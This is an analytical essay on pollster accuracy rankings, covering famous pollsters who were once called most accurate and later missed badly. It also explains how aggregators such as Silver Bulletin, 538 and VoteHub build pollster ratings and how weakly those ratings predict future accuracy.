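Lauter argued in 2017 that the poll still deserved some credit because it had detected Trump's appeal to disaffected white voters who had sat out the 2012 election. The argument has some merit, since the researchers published their data during the campaign and the poll drew attention to a group that mattered in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan. But a sample with too many rural voters would have shown strong support for Trump among these voters whether or not they were about to decide the election.

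Lauter wrote his article partly because Trump had just praised the poll in a speech to conservative activists. The corrections from the researchers and the newspaper did little to change the poll's label as the one that predicted Trump's victory. In September 2020, the Times of San Diego ran a story headlined "USC Poll That Predicted 2016 Trump Victory Shows Big National Lead for Biden". USC Dornsife lists the story under media coverage on its own polls page.

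### What researchers have measured about poll coverage

Most research on how journalists choose polls covers the campaign, not the days after the vote. In *For Whom the Poll Airs* (2016), Kathleen Searles, Martha Humphries Ginn and Jonathan Nickens compared the polls that American television networks reported during a presidential campaign with all the polls available to them. The networks were more likely to pick newsworthy results, so the polls on air gave a different picture of the race from the full set.

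Erik Gahner Larsen and Zoltán Fazekas found a similar pattern in Denmark in *Transforming Stability into Change* (2020), which covers all the political polls from several years and more than four thousand news articles about them. Most polls showed little or no real change from the previous one. Journalists were more likely to write about those that did show a change, and their articles focused on the change even when it was small enough to be chance. Both the selection of polls and the reporting made a stable race look less stable.

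Benjamin Toff interviewed journalists, analysts and pollsters in the United States for *The "Nate Silver Effect" on Political Journalism* (2019). He found that newsrooms had come to rely more on aggregators and less on their own standards when deciding which polls to report. This helps explain why Newsweek could use a VoteHub grade to decide which firms to rank, and cite Silver to support AtlasIntel's credibility.

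No comparable study of coverage after the vote seems to exist. Such a study would take all the final polls of several elections and measure which ones journalists praised, how many of those stories used provisional counts, and how often anyone corrected them. The evidence is a set of individual cases, and people remember the ones in which something went wrong. Still, the preference for unusual results probably continues after election night. A poll that stood alone and was right makes a much better story than one that agreed with the others and was right, as the USC researchers found when they started getting calls.

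### The case for ranking pollsters

Rasmussen makes the basic argument for scoring polls after an election in its 2024 article. Only election polls can be checked against an objective result, it argues, so a firm that gets elections wrong gives people little reason to trust its other polls. This is overstated, since a poll on taxes doesn't depend on guessing who will vote. But little else a pollster does is tested in public, and a firm has less reason to be careful if it expects no one to compare its numbers with the result.

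Rankings that name firms also help customers choose a pollster. The profession's own reviews, published by AAPOR, are less useful for this because they give averages by type of method rather than results for each firm.

A ranking's usefulness as a check depends mostly on whether its author states the rules. Newsweek named the races, the cutoff for inclusion, the source and date of the results, and the formula. It also listed each firm's error race by race, so anyone can test how much the order depends on the choice of races. Verasight was an interested party, but its comparison also gave enough detail for others to update it. Fordham's 2012 lists were harder to check from news stories, which repeated the order of the firms and the words "most accurate" but did not always include the estimate of Obama's lead on which the order depended.

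An editor or pollster who states the rules after the vote can still choose the ones that give a good story. They could mostly prevent this by publishing, before the vote, the list of races, the measure and the cutoff date for polls, and then waiting for certified results. The British inquiry into the 2015 polls proposed something similar for pollsters, who would register each poll before the interviews began. But a news organization that waits loses most of its audience. The final count of the House vote arrived a month after the election, during the fight over the new Congress.

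## What happened next to pollsters once named most accurate?

The *Literary Digest*, Rasmussen Reports, the Trafalgar Group, Ann Selzer and AtlasIntel each earned a reputation for accuracy and then missed badly at least once, for different reasons. Their records can be used to test the assumption that a pollster who tops a ranking is a good guide to the next election.

### The *Literary Digest* was less accurate than it looked

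The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, began polling by mail in five states in 1916 and covered the whole country from 1924. It sent ballots to people listed in telephone books, vehicle registrations, club rosters and city directories, then printed the count of ballots returned. It predicted the winner of five presidential elections in a row. In *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), its last report before that year's election, the magazine reminded readers that it had "been right in every Poll".

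Naming the winner was an easy test, because most of those elections were landslides. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, calculated the errors from the magazine's state tables.

| Election | Winner | Average overstatement of the Republican share, by state | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Coolidge (Republican) | 4.9 points | yes |
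| 1928 | Hoover (Republican) | 7.3 points | yes |
| 1932 | Roosevelt (Democrat) | 0.3 points | yes |
| 1936 | Roosevelt (Democrat) | 17.4 points | no |

Errors on the margin are roughly twice as large as errors on one candidate's share. In 1928 the *Digest* had Herbert Hoover ahead by 27.6 points nationally, and he won by 17.4. Franklin Roosevelt won by about 18 points in 1932, so the magazine could have missed by 10 points again that year and still named the right winner.

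In 1936 the Literary Digest mailed ten million ballots and got almost 2.4 million back. In those ballots, the Republican, Alf Landon, led Roosevelt 54 percent to 41. Roosevelt won the election 60.8 to 36.5, so the poll missed the margin by about 38 points. If the respondents had been a random sample, the standard error of the lead would have been about 0.06 points.

Lusinchi's *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (2012) argues that the magazine's poll failed because most of Roosevelt's supporters did not send their ballots back. The usual explanation is that the mailing list favored people with cars and telephones, who were richer and more Republican than other voters, but according to the paper, the list would not have stopped the magazine from naming the right winner.

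In 1932 the *Digest*'s ballots had Hoover ahead in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, but its editors suspected that many Democrats there had not replied and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win both states. In 1936 they again thought the figures for the two states favored the Republican too much, but this time they still expected Landon to win both. The poll overstated Landon's share in each by more than 30 points.

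The magazine could have partly corrected its poll, because its ballots asked how people had voted in 1932. About 51 percent of those who named a 1932 candidate said they had voted Republican, but less than 40 percent of all voters had. Lohr and Brick (2017) showed that if the magazine had weighted its responses by 1932 vote, the poll would have shown Roosevelt winning a majority of electoral votes. According to Chance and colleagues, the weighted poll would still have shown the popular vote about tied, so the correction would have removed only about a third of the 38-point error. Even among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who replied favored Landon more than those who did not.

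In 1932 the researcher Claude Robinson suggested another remedy, subtracting the magazine's previous error in each state. For 1928 this would have cut the typical state's miss on the margin from 12 points to 6. It would have overcorrected in 1932, when the Republican lean almost vanished, and undercorrected in 1936. The *Digest* usually leaned Republican, but the size of the lean changed too much between elections for anyone to subtract it reliably.

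### Rasmussen and Trafalgar kept the same lean

Rasmussen Reports polls by telephone and online. It weights likely voters to a party mix based on exit polls from earlier elections, which in 2024 was 35 percent Democratic, 33 percent Republican and 32 percent independent. It won praise after the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections, and in 2008 it was among the leaders in Panagopoulos's early ranking. Based on the final count, it missed Obama's margin by 1.2 points.

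In 2010 Rasmussen did much worse. Silver's *Rasmussen Polls Were Biased and Inaccurate; Quinnipiac, SurveyUSA Performed Strongly* (2010), quoted in Media Matters' *Rasmussen*, reviewed the polls that the firm released in the last three weeks of the campaign. The 105 polls for senator and governor missed the margin by 5.8 points on average, and 13 of them missed by 10 or more. A poll of the Senate race in Hawaii was 40 points off, the largest error in Silver's database, which went back to 1998. Most other firms did better that year, and Rasmussen's polls overstated Republicans by almost 4 points on average. Still, an average miss of 5.8 points is not extraordinary for state polls, since those of the 2022 Senate races missed by 4.8.

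In 2012, Rasmussen Reports had Mitt Romney ahead by one point, but Obama won by 3.9. The firm says it was the most accurate pollster of 2016, and its national polls did well again in 2024. Its final 2026 House poll, *Generic Congressional Ballot*, had Democrats ahead 49 to 43 among 1,442 likely voters. Based on the December 2 count, that poll was off by 8.2 points.

Trafalgar, a Republican firm run by Robert Cahaly, became known in 2016. Its last polls had Trump 2 points ahead in Michigan and 1 point ahead in Pennsylvania, while most pollsters had Clinton leading in both. Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. Cahaly believed that some Trump supporters would not admit their choice to a pollster, so the firm also asked people how they thought their neighbors would vote.

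In 2020 Trafalgar had Trump ahead by 4.3 points in Georgia, 2.5 in Michigan, 2.5 in Arizona and 1.9 in Pennsylvania, according to Raw Story's *Democrats fretting about polls should remember*. Biden won all four states, so Trafalgar missed by 4.5, 5.3, 2.8 and 3.1 points. Its average miss was 3.9 points, while state polls in general missed by 4.8. This helps explain how the forecasting site 538 could rate the firm A-minus for accuracy in 2021, a grade that Campbell recalls in an essay for the University of California Press.

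Trafalgar then missed by far more in 2022. Campbell notes that it had the Republican Don Bolduc narrowly ahead in New Hampshire's Senate race, which he lost by 9 points. It also had Tudor Dixon ahead for governor of Michigan, a race she lost by 10.5. According to an interviewer quoted in Raw Story's *GOP pollster explains why his midterms polls were way off*, Trafalgar's Senate polls overstated Republicans by 7.5 points on average. Newsweek's *Most accurate pollster of 2016’s red wave predictions failed* checked two dozen of Trafalgar's late polls. Only five had the right winner and came within their margin of error, though six races were still undecided.

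The table compares both firms with other pollsters. A positive error means the polls were too Democratic. Trafalgar is compared with all state presidential polls in 2016 and 2020 and with polls for all offices in 2022, so those rows are approximate. Rasmussen is compared with the polling average for the House vote.

| Polls | Firm's error | Average poll's error | Firm compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
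| Trafalgar, 2016, Michigan and Pennsylvania | −1.0 | +3.3 | 4.3 more Republican |
| Trafalgar, 2020, four states | −3.9 | +4.0 | 7.9 more Republican |
| Trafalgar, 2022, Senate races | −7.5 | −0.6 | 6.9 more Republican |
| Rasmussen, 2024, House vote | 0.0 | +2.7 | 2.7 more Republican |
| Rasmussen, 2026, House vote | −8.2 | −5.4 | 2.8 more Republican |

Rasmussen's House polls were almost the same distance from the polling average in 2024 and 2026. Its 2024 poll was exactly right and its 2026 poll missed by more than 8 points because other polls had gone from being too Democratic to being too Republican. Trafalgar's distance from the average also barely changed between 2020 and 2022. In 2020, the average was about 4 points too Democratic, and Trafalgar's lean made its own polls about 4 points too Republican. In 2022, the average had no Democratic error for that lean to offset.

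Pollsters whose results leaned Republican looked insightful while other polls kept underestimating Trump. But polls have underestimated each party about equally often since modern polling began in the 1930s, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025).

In *Don't Blame Polling* (2024), a newspaper article written after Trump's second win, Nate Silver noted the same reversal among Republican-leaning firms in general, which had a bad year in 2022 but were mostly accurate in 2024. In *What makes the "best pollsters" of 2024 so accurate?*, Morris (2025) found that some of the best pollsters of 2024 had been among the worst in 2018 and 2022, showed much better results for Republicans than other surveys did, and disclosed the least about their methods. He attributed their accuracy to a mixture of experimentation and "biased estimates that get lucky".

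A fixed Republican lean would produce the first two findings. The third makes that explanation hard to check, because outsiders can't reproduce a firm's weighting without knowing its weights. Morris competes with these firms, but the 2026 results have since supported what he said about Rasmussen.

### Ann Selzer trusted her sample

Ann Selzer, who ran the Iowa Poll for the *Des Moines Register* for decades, became nationally known in 2008, when her last poll before the Democratic caucuses had Barack Obama 7 points ahead of Hillary Clinton. Obama led partly because the poll found an unusual number of people planning to attend for the first time. He won by about 8. In both 2016 and 2020, her final general election poll had Donald Trump 7 points ahead in Iowa, when most others showed a closer race. Trump won the state by 9.4 points in 2016 and 8.2 in 2020.

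Selzer's method was the opposite of Rasmussen's. Her interviewers phoned randomly chosen numbers, and she weighted the results by little more than age, sex and where in Iowa people lived. She did not adjust her samples to match the party mix or the vote of an earlier election. Her polls could therefore detect a new kind of electorate that models based on past turnout would have missed. But her method did little to correct for one side's supporters becoming less willing to answer.

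Ann Selzer's last Iowa poll, released days before the 2024 election, had Kamala Harris ahead of Trump 47 to 44. Trump won the state by 13 points, so the poll missed by 16 points (*Will the 2026 midterms be a 'blue wave'?*). With about 800 likely voters, the lead had a standard error of 3.4 points. The miss was almost five times that, too large to be explained by bad luck in drawing the sample.

Most of the error was in Trump's share. He got almost 56 percent, 12 points more than in the poll, while Harris got 4 to 5 points less. Polls across the country also underestimated Trump's share that year, but by much less. The most likely explanation is that many Trump voters did not take part in the poll, the light weighting could not make up for their absence, and some late deciders added to the error.

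Selzer's case differs from Trafalgar's because she had no steady lean towards Democrats that earlier elections had hidden. Her 2016 and 2020 polls were more favorable to Trump than most and turned out to be right. Those polls were good evidence that her method had worked in Iowa, but much weaker evidence that it would keep working, because it depended on both parties' supporters answering the phone at similar rates. She retired soon afterwards.

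### AtlasIntel: skill, or a lean that suited the year?

AtlasIntel, a Brazilian company, credits its accuracy to recruiting respondents online and to its system for weighting their answers. 538 named it the most accurate pollster of 2020, and after the 2024 election the firm announced on its website that it had been the most accurate for the "2nd Time in a Row". ActiVote, a polling company that put itself eighth, ranked 136 pollsters by accuracy on 1,349 polls from the last 30 days of the 2024 campaign. AtlasIntel, with 124 polls, came first, the Washington Examiner reported. One lucky sample can't explain a record that large, but all 124 polls came from one campaign and relied on one view of who would vote.

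A year later, its final poll in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, ahead by 1 point, and she won by 14. It also understated the Democrat's win in Virginia. In *Will the 2026 midterms be a ‘blue wave’?*, Campbell cites this as a warning that past results don't guarantee future ones. The almost exact national House poll followed in 2026.

| AtlasIntel's last poll | AtlasIntel | Polling average | Result | AtlasIntel's miss |
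|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, national, 2024 | R +1 | D +1 | R +1.5 | 0.5 |
| New Jersey governor, 2025 | D +1 | – | D +14 | 13 |
| House, national, 2026 | D +14.1 | D +8.8 | D +14.2 | 0.1 |
| North Carolina Senate, 2026 | D +14.9 | D +11.0 | D +19.6 | 4.7 |
| Texas Senate, 2026 | D +5.9 | D +2.6 | D +12.1 | 6.2 |

The 2026 results rule out the simplest explanation for AtlasIntel's success in 2024, that it had a fixed Republican lean in a year when other polls were too Democratic. In 2024 its polls were about 2 points more Republican than the average national poll. With the same lean, its 2026 House poll would have had Democrats ahead by about 7 points, close to Rasmussen's 6, and would have missed by about 7. Instead it was 5.3 points more Democratic than the average. Its polls in North Carolina, Texas and Kansas were also 3 or 4 points more Democratic than the others.

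Chance alone probably didn't move the firm's polls that far relative to the average. If each national poll had about 2,000 respondents, chance would produce a change of 7.3 points about one time in 50.

The case for skill is that AtlasIntel was right when the industry was wrong in both directions, and also did well in 2022, when the industry was about right. All Polls USA's *AtlasIntel polls* scores its last House poll that year as 0.2 points off each party's share of the two-party vote, or about 0.4 on the margin. AtlasIntel therefore came within a point of the national result in three elections in a row.

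Suppose 36 ordinary firms polled all three elections. Suppose also that each year their polls scattered around the industry's average with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that this average missed the result by as much as it actually did. By luck alone, at least one of the 36 would come within a point of the result all three times about 9 percent of the time. That low probability is some evidence, though not strong, that AtlasIntel has a better method, because the calculation uses the three contests where the firm is known to have done well and leaves out New Jersey.

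AtlasIntel's chief executive, Andrei Roman, responded to the New Jersey result by saying that the firm runs hundreds of polls a year and would "inevitably get a couple wrong". This is reasonable up to a point. An ordinary firm whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 points would miss by 13 points or more about once in 870 polls, so if it published 200 independent polls, it would have about a one in five chance of at least one such miss.

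But AtlasIntel understated the Democrat's support in both New Jersey and Virginia, the two most prominent state races of 2025. Roman added that misses were most likely when turnout patterns shift dramatically. If the firm's skill lies in judging who will vote, it should instead do best when turnout shifts.

AtlasIntel may also have changed its method after its miss in New Jersey. Roman said then that the firm was always looking to improve. Six weeks later, in mid-December 2025, its national poll had Democrats 16 points ahead for the House. Most other pollsters were still guarding against underestimating Republicans again, while AtlasIntel had most recently underestimated Democrats badly. If it adjusted for that, it would have been well placed for 2026.

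Such a change could reflect real learning about a new electorate, or it could be the kind of correction Robinson proposed to the *Digest*, which improves a poll if its next error resembles the last one but makes it worse otherwise. The published results fit either explanation. AtlasIntel could help settle the question by publishing the turnout assumptions behind its 2025 and 2026 polls.

Morris's 2025 criticism therefore fits AtlasIntel less well than it fits Rasmussen. AtlasIntel was probably not among the firms that did badly in 2018, since All Polls USA lists none of its polls before 2020, and its 2022 House poll was good. Overall, AtlasIntel is probably somewhat better than an ordinary firm at polling national votes. Its state polls can still be far off, as in North Carolina and Texas in 2026, although the polling averages there missed by more.

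### The famous names are a selected group

These five pollsters are well known partly because of what happened after their successes. Firms that topped a ranking once and then had ordinary results get less attention. Accounts of how polling went wrong rarely mention Democracy Corps, which finished first in the final version of the 2012 Fordham list, IBD/TIPP, which was Fortune's most accurate pollster of 2020, or OnMessage, which led Silver Bulletin's list for 2024. They also rarely mention SurveyUSA and Quinnipiac, which did well in Silver's 2010 review.

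A bad miss also gets more attention when the pollster has a strong reputation. Selzer's Iowa poll missed by 16 points and made national headlines. The 2024 New Hampshire poll that Pasek and colleagues mention missed by 25.6 points, but hardly anyone outside the profession remembers it.

Almost any firm will have a failure if followed for long enough. An ordinary firm misses by more than 10 points about once in 80 polls, which gives it a 53 percent chance of at least one such miss over 60 independent polls. So it isn't surprising that each of the five stumbled. Most of them would probably have had a bad result eventually even if they had been better than average all along, and regression toward the mean would make the results after an unusually accurate poll look disappointing.

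For the same reason, the five histories can't show how often a top-ranked pollster does badly next time, or whether it does worse than a firm that nobody praised. Finding out would require listing every firm that came near the top in each election, including the forgotten ones, and comparing its next result with those of all other firms in the same races. The histories are more useful for showing how a reputation can fail. The *Digest* had never been as accurate as its record of picking winners implied, while Rasmussen and Trafalgar had leans that suited some elections and not others. Selzer's method stopped working when the people who answered her calls changed.

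## Do aggregators' pollster ratings predict who will be accurate next time?

Pollster ratings are a fairer test of whether accuracy lasts than the histories of famous pollsters. Aggregators grade hundreds of firms, most of them obscure, and publish the grades before the next election, so anyone can check afterwards whether firms rated A were more accurate than firms rated C.

Nate Silver started the best-known pollster ratings at 538 and now publishes them at Silver Bulletin. The January 2026 update covered more than 500 pollsters, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026). After Silver left, 538 rated pollsters with a new formula until ABC News closed the site in March 2025. VoteHub, whose grades Newsweek used, has its own formula.

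Aggregators' ratings seem to predict later accuracy, but only weakly. A top-rated firm's polls will probably miss by half a point to a point less than an ordinary firm's. The error that all polls share has averaged about 2.4 points over the last six national elections, so it matters more than the choice of firm.

### From old polls to a score

Analysts start with each poll's absolute error on the margin. Silver Bulletin uses polls from the last three weeks before general elections for president, governor and Congress, and before presidential primaries, going back to 1998. These polls miss by an average of 5.9 points. Counting three weeks of polls instead of just the last one makes the score harder to game. A 2010 critique of the ratings by the rival site Pollster.com, now on HuffPost, describes pollsters whose numbers bounced around before "magically" matching everyone else's at the end.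 But the rule can also worsen the score of a firm that correctly measured opinion two weeks before voters changed their minds.

A pollster's rating also depends on which elections the aggregator counts. Marquette showed Francesca Hong leading by 31 points in the 2026 Wisconsin primary, which she lost. That miss won't hurt Marquette's Silver Bulletin rating, because the only primaries Silver Bulletin counts are presidential ones.

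Raw errors are unfair to firms that poll difficult contests. Polls of the 2024 presidential primaries missed by 9.7 points on average, as Silver noted in a passage quoted by Political Wire, while polls of that year's presidential election missed by 3.4 and Senate polls by 4.1. Suppose Firm X polled all three kinds of contest:

| Contest in 2024 | Average poll's miss | Firm X's miss | Difference |
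|---|---|---|---|
| President | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Senate | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Presidential primary | 9.7 | 7.0 | −2.7 |
| Average | 5.7 | 4.7 | −1.1 |

Firm Y polled only the presidential election and missed by 3.5 points. Its raw error was more than a point smaller than X's, but X did 1.1 points better than other polls of the same contests, while Y did 0.1 points worse.

Elections are also harder to poll in some years than in others. AAPOR's task force on the 2024 polls (2025) found that polls of governors' races missed by an average of 7.3 points in 2020 and 5.0 points in 2024. A 6-point miss was therefore better than average in 2020 but worse than average in 2024.

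Silver Bulletin's main measure, Advanced Plus-Minus, compares a firm's average error with other pollsters' errors in the same election and adjusts for how hard each race is to poll. Negative scores are better. On a relative measure like this, AtlasIntel's 6.2-point miss in the 2026 Texas Senate race would help its score, because the polling average there was off by 9.5 points. The weakness of relative measures is that a firm also gets credit for leaning toward a party in a year when most polls underestimate that party.

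### Counting bias as well as error

In January 2024, 538 started scoring firms on bias (whether their misses favored one party) as well as error. 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) explains the change with two imaginary firms that each ran three polls of the 2020 presidential race, which Joe Biden won by 4 points.

| | Biden's lead in its three polls | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
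| Pollster A | +6, +7, +8 | 3 | 3 points too Democratic |
| Pollster B | +8, +12, −2 | 6 | 2 points too Democratic |

Pollster A is more accurate, but an average of many polls like A's would still be off by 3 points, compared with 2 points for polls like B's. An aggregator therefore has a reason to value B that a reader looking at a single poll does not. 538 averaged the two measures into a score called POLLSCORE, which estimates how much better or worse a pollster is than a "replacement-level" pollster who polled the same contests.

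Including bias makes sense, but bias takes a long time to measure. A firm that started polling in 2016 has been through six national elections. In four of them the average poll was off by at least 2.7 points in one direction or the other, so the firm's average bias depends on how far those errors happen to cancel out.

### Why six good polls should move a rating only a little

Analysts allow for luck by mixing a firm's own record with a target, the score they would assume for a firm they knew nothing about:

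rating = n/(n + k) × firm's own average + k/(n + k) × target

Here n is the number of polls, and k is the number of polls at which the firm's record and the target count equally. With a target of zero, this gives the same discount as the formula for a firm's future advantage. The value of k is the variance that luck adds to a single miss, divided by the variance of firms' true average misses. For the earlier mixture of good and ordinary firms, k was 5.3/0.10, or 53. If firms' true average misses vary more, with a standard deviation of half a point, k is 5.3/0.25, or about 20.

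Suppose a firm has beaten expectations by 2 points on average, so its own average is −2. Suppose also that k is 20 and the target is zero.

| Polls | Weight on the firm's own record | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% | −0.5 |
| 20 | 50% | −1.0 |
| 41 | 67% | −1.3 |
| 200 | 91% | −1.8 |

With six polls, the firm keeps about half a point of its 2-point advantage. If k is 53, it keeps only 0.2 points. A discount this heavy is reasonable because luck in a single miss has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a six-poll average has a standard error of 0.94. A firm with no special skill would beat expectations by 2 points or more about one time in 60. Among 500 such firms with six polls each, about eight would do it. (The 41 in the table is the average number of polls per firm in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which covers presidential elections from 2004 to 2016.)

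A pollster with a long, accurate record loses its high rating slowly. Ann Selzer's polls missed by 12.8 points on average in 2023 and 2024, the largest error on Silver Bulletin's list of firms with at least five polls, yet her firm kept a B+. If a firm has 60 old polls that beat expectations by 1 point and five new ones that fell short by 8, its overall average is still 0.3 points better than expected. Silver Bulletin gives recent years more weight, so its ratings fall somewhat faster than a simple average would.

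The formula assumes that polls are independent, but a firm's polls in one election are not. Comparing them with other polls of the same races removes the error that all the polls shared, but not the firm's own lean, which can make the firm look accurate in every race that year. The table gives 20 polls a weight of 50 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they contain as much information as 1.9 independent polls and should get a weight of about 9 percent.

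OnMessage, which had the smallest average error of 2024, may have benefited from this. Silver Bulletin raised OnMessage's grade from B/C to A after that one election.

### Credit for openness and penalties for herding

Analysts also have to choose the target towards which they pull a firm's score, and that choice caused an argument in 2010. Silver had found, with about 95 percent confidence, that scores held up better over time for firms publicly committed to disclosing their methods, so he pulled those firms' scores towards a better target than everyone else's. Pollster.com objected that this gave them a bonus of up to half a point, with the largest bonuses going to firms with the fewest polls.

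That pattern follows from the formula. With six polls and a k of 20, the target has 77 percent of the weight in a firm's rating. If the target for open firms is half a point better than the target for other firms, an open firm and another firm with identical records end up 0.4 points apart. With 200 polls each, they end up 0.05 points apart.

The bonus had a large effect on the rankings. Open firms held 23 of the top 30 places among 262 pollsters. When Pollster.com approximated Silver's method with a single target for everyone, open firms held seven of those places, and nine firms that had received the bonus fell by 100 places or more. According to the critique, signing AAPOR's Transparency Initiative a few weeks earlier could not have made a firm more accurate over the previous decade. AAPOR had also asked people not to draw conclusions about firms missing from its list.

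Silver defended the scores by saying they were meant to forecast future accuracy and to weight polls in election models, not to describe past accuracy. That is a good reason to use openness in a model but a weak reason to publish the scores as a ranking, because readers will assume that the tenth-ranked firm has the tenth-best record.

538's 2024 version reported the credit for transparency as a separate Transparency Score. 538 gave every poll since 2016 a point for each of ten criteria it met, such as publishing the question wording, and added credit for firms that joined AAPOR's initiative or shared their data with the Roper Center, an archive of polls at Cornell University. It then combined the Transparency Score with POLLSCORE into a rating from half a star to three stars, so a firm could no longer reach the top on accuracy alone.

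According to Stevenson, VoteHub's scorecards rate pollsters on percent error, relative error, house effect, herding error and the share of polls that fell within their stated margins of error. At least two of these measures can penalize a good pollster.

To set a herding penalty, an analyst typically compares how far a firm's polls are from earlier polls with how far they should be by chance. Polls of 800 people should, on average, be about 3 points from the average of the previous ten polls. If a firm's polls are only 1.5 points away, the analyst can add the 1.5-point shortfall to the firm's error. But weighting on party or past vote can reduce the expected distance to about 1.9 points, and most of the penalty would then be undeserved.

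Counting polls that finish within their margins of error rewards firms that report wide margins. AtlasIntel missed the lead by 2.5 points in Ohio in 2026 and reported a margin of ±2. Allowing for a design effect of 1.5 would have made the margin ±2.8. If VoteHub compares the miss on the lead with the reported margin, as Stevenson does, the poll would fail with the first margin but pass with the second. Reporting realistic margins is good practice, but it doesn't make a firm's estimates more accurate.

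None of these methods reliably catches invented data. In 2010, Silver struck out the name of one firm, Strategic Vision, because he had concluded that its polls were probably fake. Its accuracy score would still have put it in the top 30, with or without the openness bonus. Anyone who makes up numbers close to the published average will score well. Silver Bulletin separately bans firms that it knows or suspects have faked data.

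### Do highly rated firms stay accurate?

The cleanest test would compare the ratings issued before an election with every firm's errors in that election. There is little published evidence on this question, and most of it is indirect.

538's best evidence was about openness. It compared firms that had joined AAPOR's initiative or shared their data with the Roper Center by December 2023 to firms that had done neither. In 2000, the open firms were about 2.3 points more accurate than an average pollster and more than 3.5 points more accurate than the others. The advantage had shrunk to about 1.8 points by 2022 but was still statistically significant. It probably overstates how well openness predicts accuracy, because 538 classified firms by their status in 2023, then looked back at their earlier polls. A careless firm that polled in 2000 and closed in 2005 could never have joined the initiative.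 Mark Blumenthal also found that firms that disclosed more were more accurate in 2022, which is a fairer comparison but covers only one election.

*Polls Ratings in 2016 and 2020*, an analysis of 538's data, found that very few of the firms with an A in 2016 kept it in 2020, while most of the firms with a D moved up. The paper suggests that 538 lost confidence in firms that missed Trump's first win and that pollsters had fixed their methods. Regression toward the mean would produce the same pattern even if no firm changed its methods, because some of the A firms had been lucky and some of the D firms unlucky. Part of the movement also came from a change in grading, since 538 gave far more firms a B/C in 2020.

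In March 2021, 538 gave an A+ to four pollsters, listed in Political Wire's *The Top Rated Pollsters* (2021): Selzer, ABC News and the Washington Post, the New York Times and Siena, and IBD/TIPP. The next year was a strong one for "blue-chip pollsters", in Silver Bulletin's words. In 2024 the four had mixed results. The Washington Post and TIPP each missed by about 2 points on average, which was excellent, but Selzer had the worst record on Silver Bulletin's list, and Times/Siena was not among the top performers. Earlier that year, Silver's update had put Selzer and Times/Siena at the top of the ratings.

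Older evidence is similarly mixed. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* described YouGov and Public Policy Polling as arguably the best performers in presidential polls from 2004 to 2016. In 2024, Public Policy Polling was one of the two best firms on Advanced Plus-Minus, though its score was based on few polls. YouGov's polls were too Democratic that year and too Republican in 2026.

Rankings based on one election predict even less. Daily Kos' *The most accurate pollsters of 2014* listed a Republican firm and the University of New Hampshire's polling center, which the site had often criticized, as tied for first, and its author doubted that finishing first meant much. ActiVote's 2024 ranking, reported by the Washington Examiner, placed Selzer last and Rasmussen Reports in the top five. Two years later, Rasmussen missed the House vote by 8 points.

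AAPOR's findings on 2024 only partly support the way ratings work. Firms that conducted more polls had slightly smaller errors, which fits the n/(n + k) formula, because it favors prolific firms with good results. But the relationship was weak, and several firms with few polls did very well. The firms with the longest histories were not the most accurate, so there is no reason to prefer a firm because it has polled since 1998.

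### How precise is a rank?

538 tested the stability of its 2024 pollster rankings by running the rating program 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the polls. Many firms' ranks varied widely. The test shows how much a rank depends on which polls a firm happened to publish, but not whether the firm will do well next time, since a firm whose method later stops working could still rank consistently in all 1,000 runs. 538 advised readers to look at a firm's general position and ignore small differences.

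Silver gave similar advice in 2010. He put the margin of error on a firm's score at about ±0.4 points, which implies a margin of nearly ±0.6 points on the difference between two firms' scores, and the scores varied little from firm to firm. He was confident only that the top dozen or so firms were skilled and the bottom dozen or so were not. A commenter on Pollster.com concluded that the ratings could sort pollsters into three groups: "Probably good, probably bad and everyone else."

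Newsweek's 2026 ranking gives VoteHub's grades a small test of this kind.

| Firm | VoteHub grade | Average miss in 2026 Senate toss-ups | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | A | 2.10 | 1st |
| AtlasIntel | B | 2.42 | 2nd |
| YouGov | B | 3.98 | 3rd |
| InsiderAdvantage | A | 4.88 | 4th |
| Emerson | B | 7.15 | 5th |

The A firms came first and fourth. As expected, they were more accurate on average, missing by 3.5 points compared with 4.5 for the B firms. But if VoteHub had assigned its two A ratings at random, the A firms would have done at least this well four times in ten, counting any two places that add up to five or less. InsiderAdvantage also didn't poll Texas, where the other firms did badly, so its result would look worse after adjusting for how hard each race was to poll.

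### Does weighting by rating improve an average?

Most aggregators use ratings to decide how much each poll counts. Silver Bulletin bases a poll's influence on the pollster's rating, the sample size and how recent the poll is. plusminus4, which publishes its exact weights, gives a firm with an A+ from Silver Bulletin a weight of 1, subtracts 0.05 for each grade step below that, and gives an ungraded firm 0.65. It multiplies that weight by the square root of the sample size and other factors, so, all else equal, an ungraded firm's poll of about 1,900 people counts as much as an A+ firm's poll of 800. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* weights its national average by VoteHub's scorecard instead.

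Even perfect ratings can't improve an average much when there are plenty of polls. Suppose the errors specific to each firm have a standard deviation of 3 points for good firms, 4 for ordinary firms and 6 for bad firms, and an analyst knows which firm is which and weights them optimally. The table gives the typical error of the average, first with no shared error and then with a shared error of 3.5 points, the size of the 2026 miss.

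| Polls in the average | Plain, no shared error | Weighted, no shared error | Plain, shared error of 3.5 | Weighted, shared error of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good, 5 ordinary | 1.12 | 1.07 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 1.50 | 1.20 | 3.81 | 3.70 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 3.35 | 2.68 | 4.85 | 4.41 |

Weighting polls by pollster rating is useful when there are only two or three polls and one firm is much worse than the others. In a heavily polled race with a large shared error, the difference would be too small to notice.

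The 2026 polls fit this pattern. Averaging the final polls from Newsweek's five firms in each of its six Senate races typically misses the result by about 3.2 points. Giving the firms VoteHub graded A twice the weight of those it graded B also produces a miss of about 3.2 points. The extra weight for Times/Siena reduced the error, but the extra weight for InsiderAdvantage raised it by about as much.

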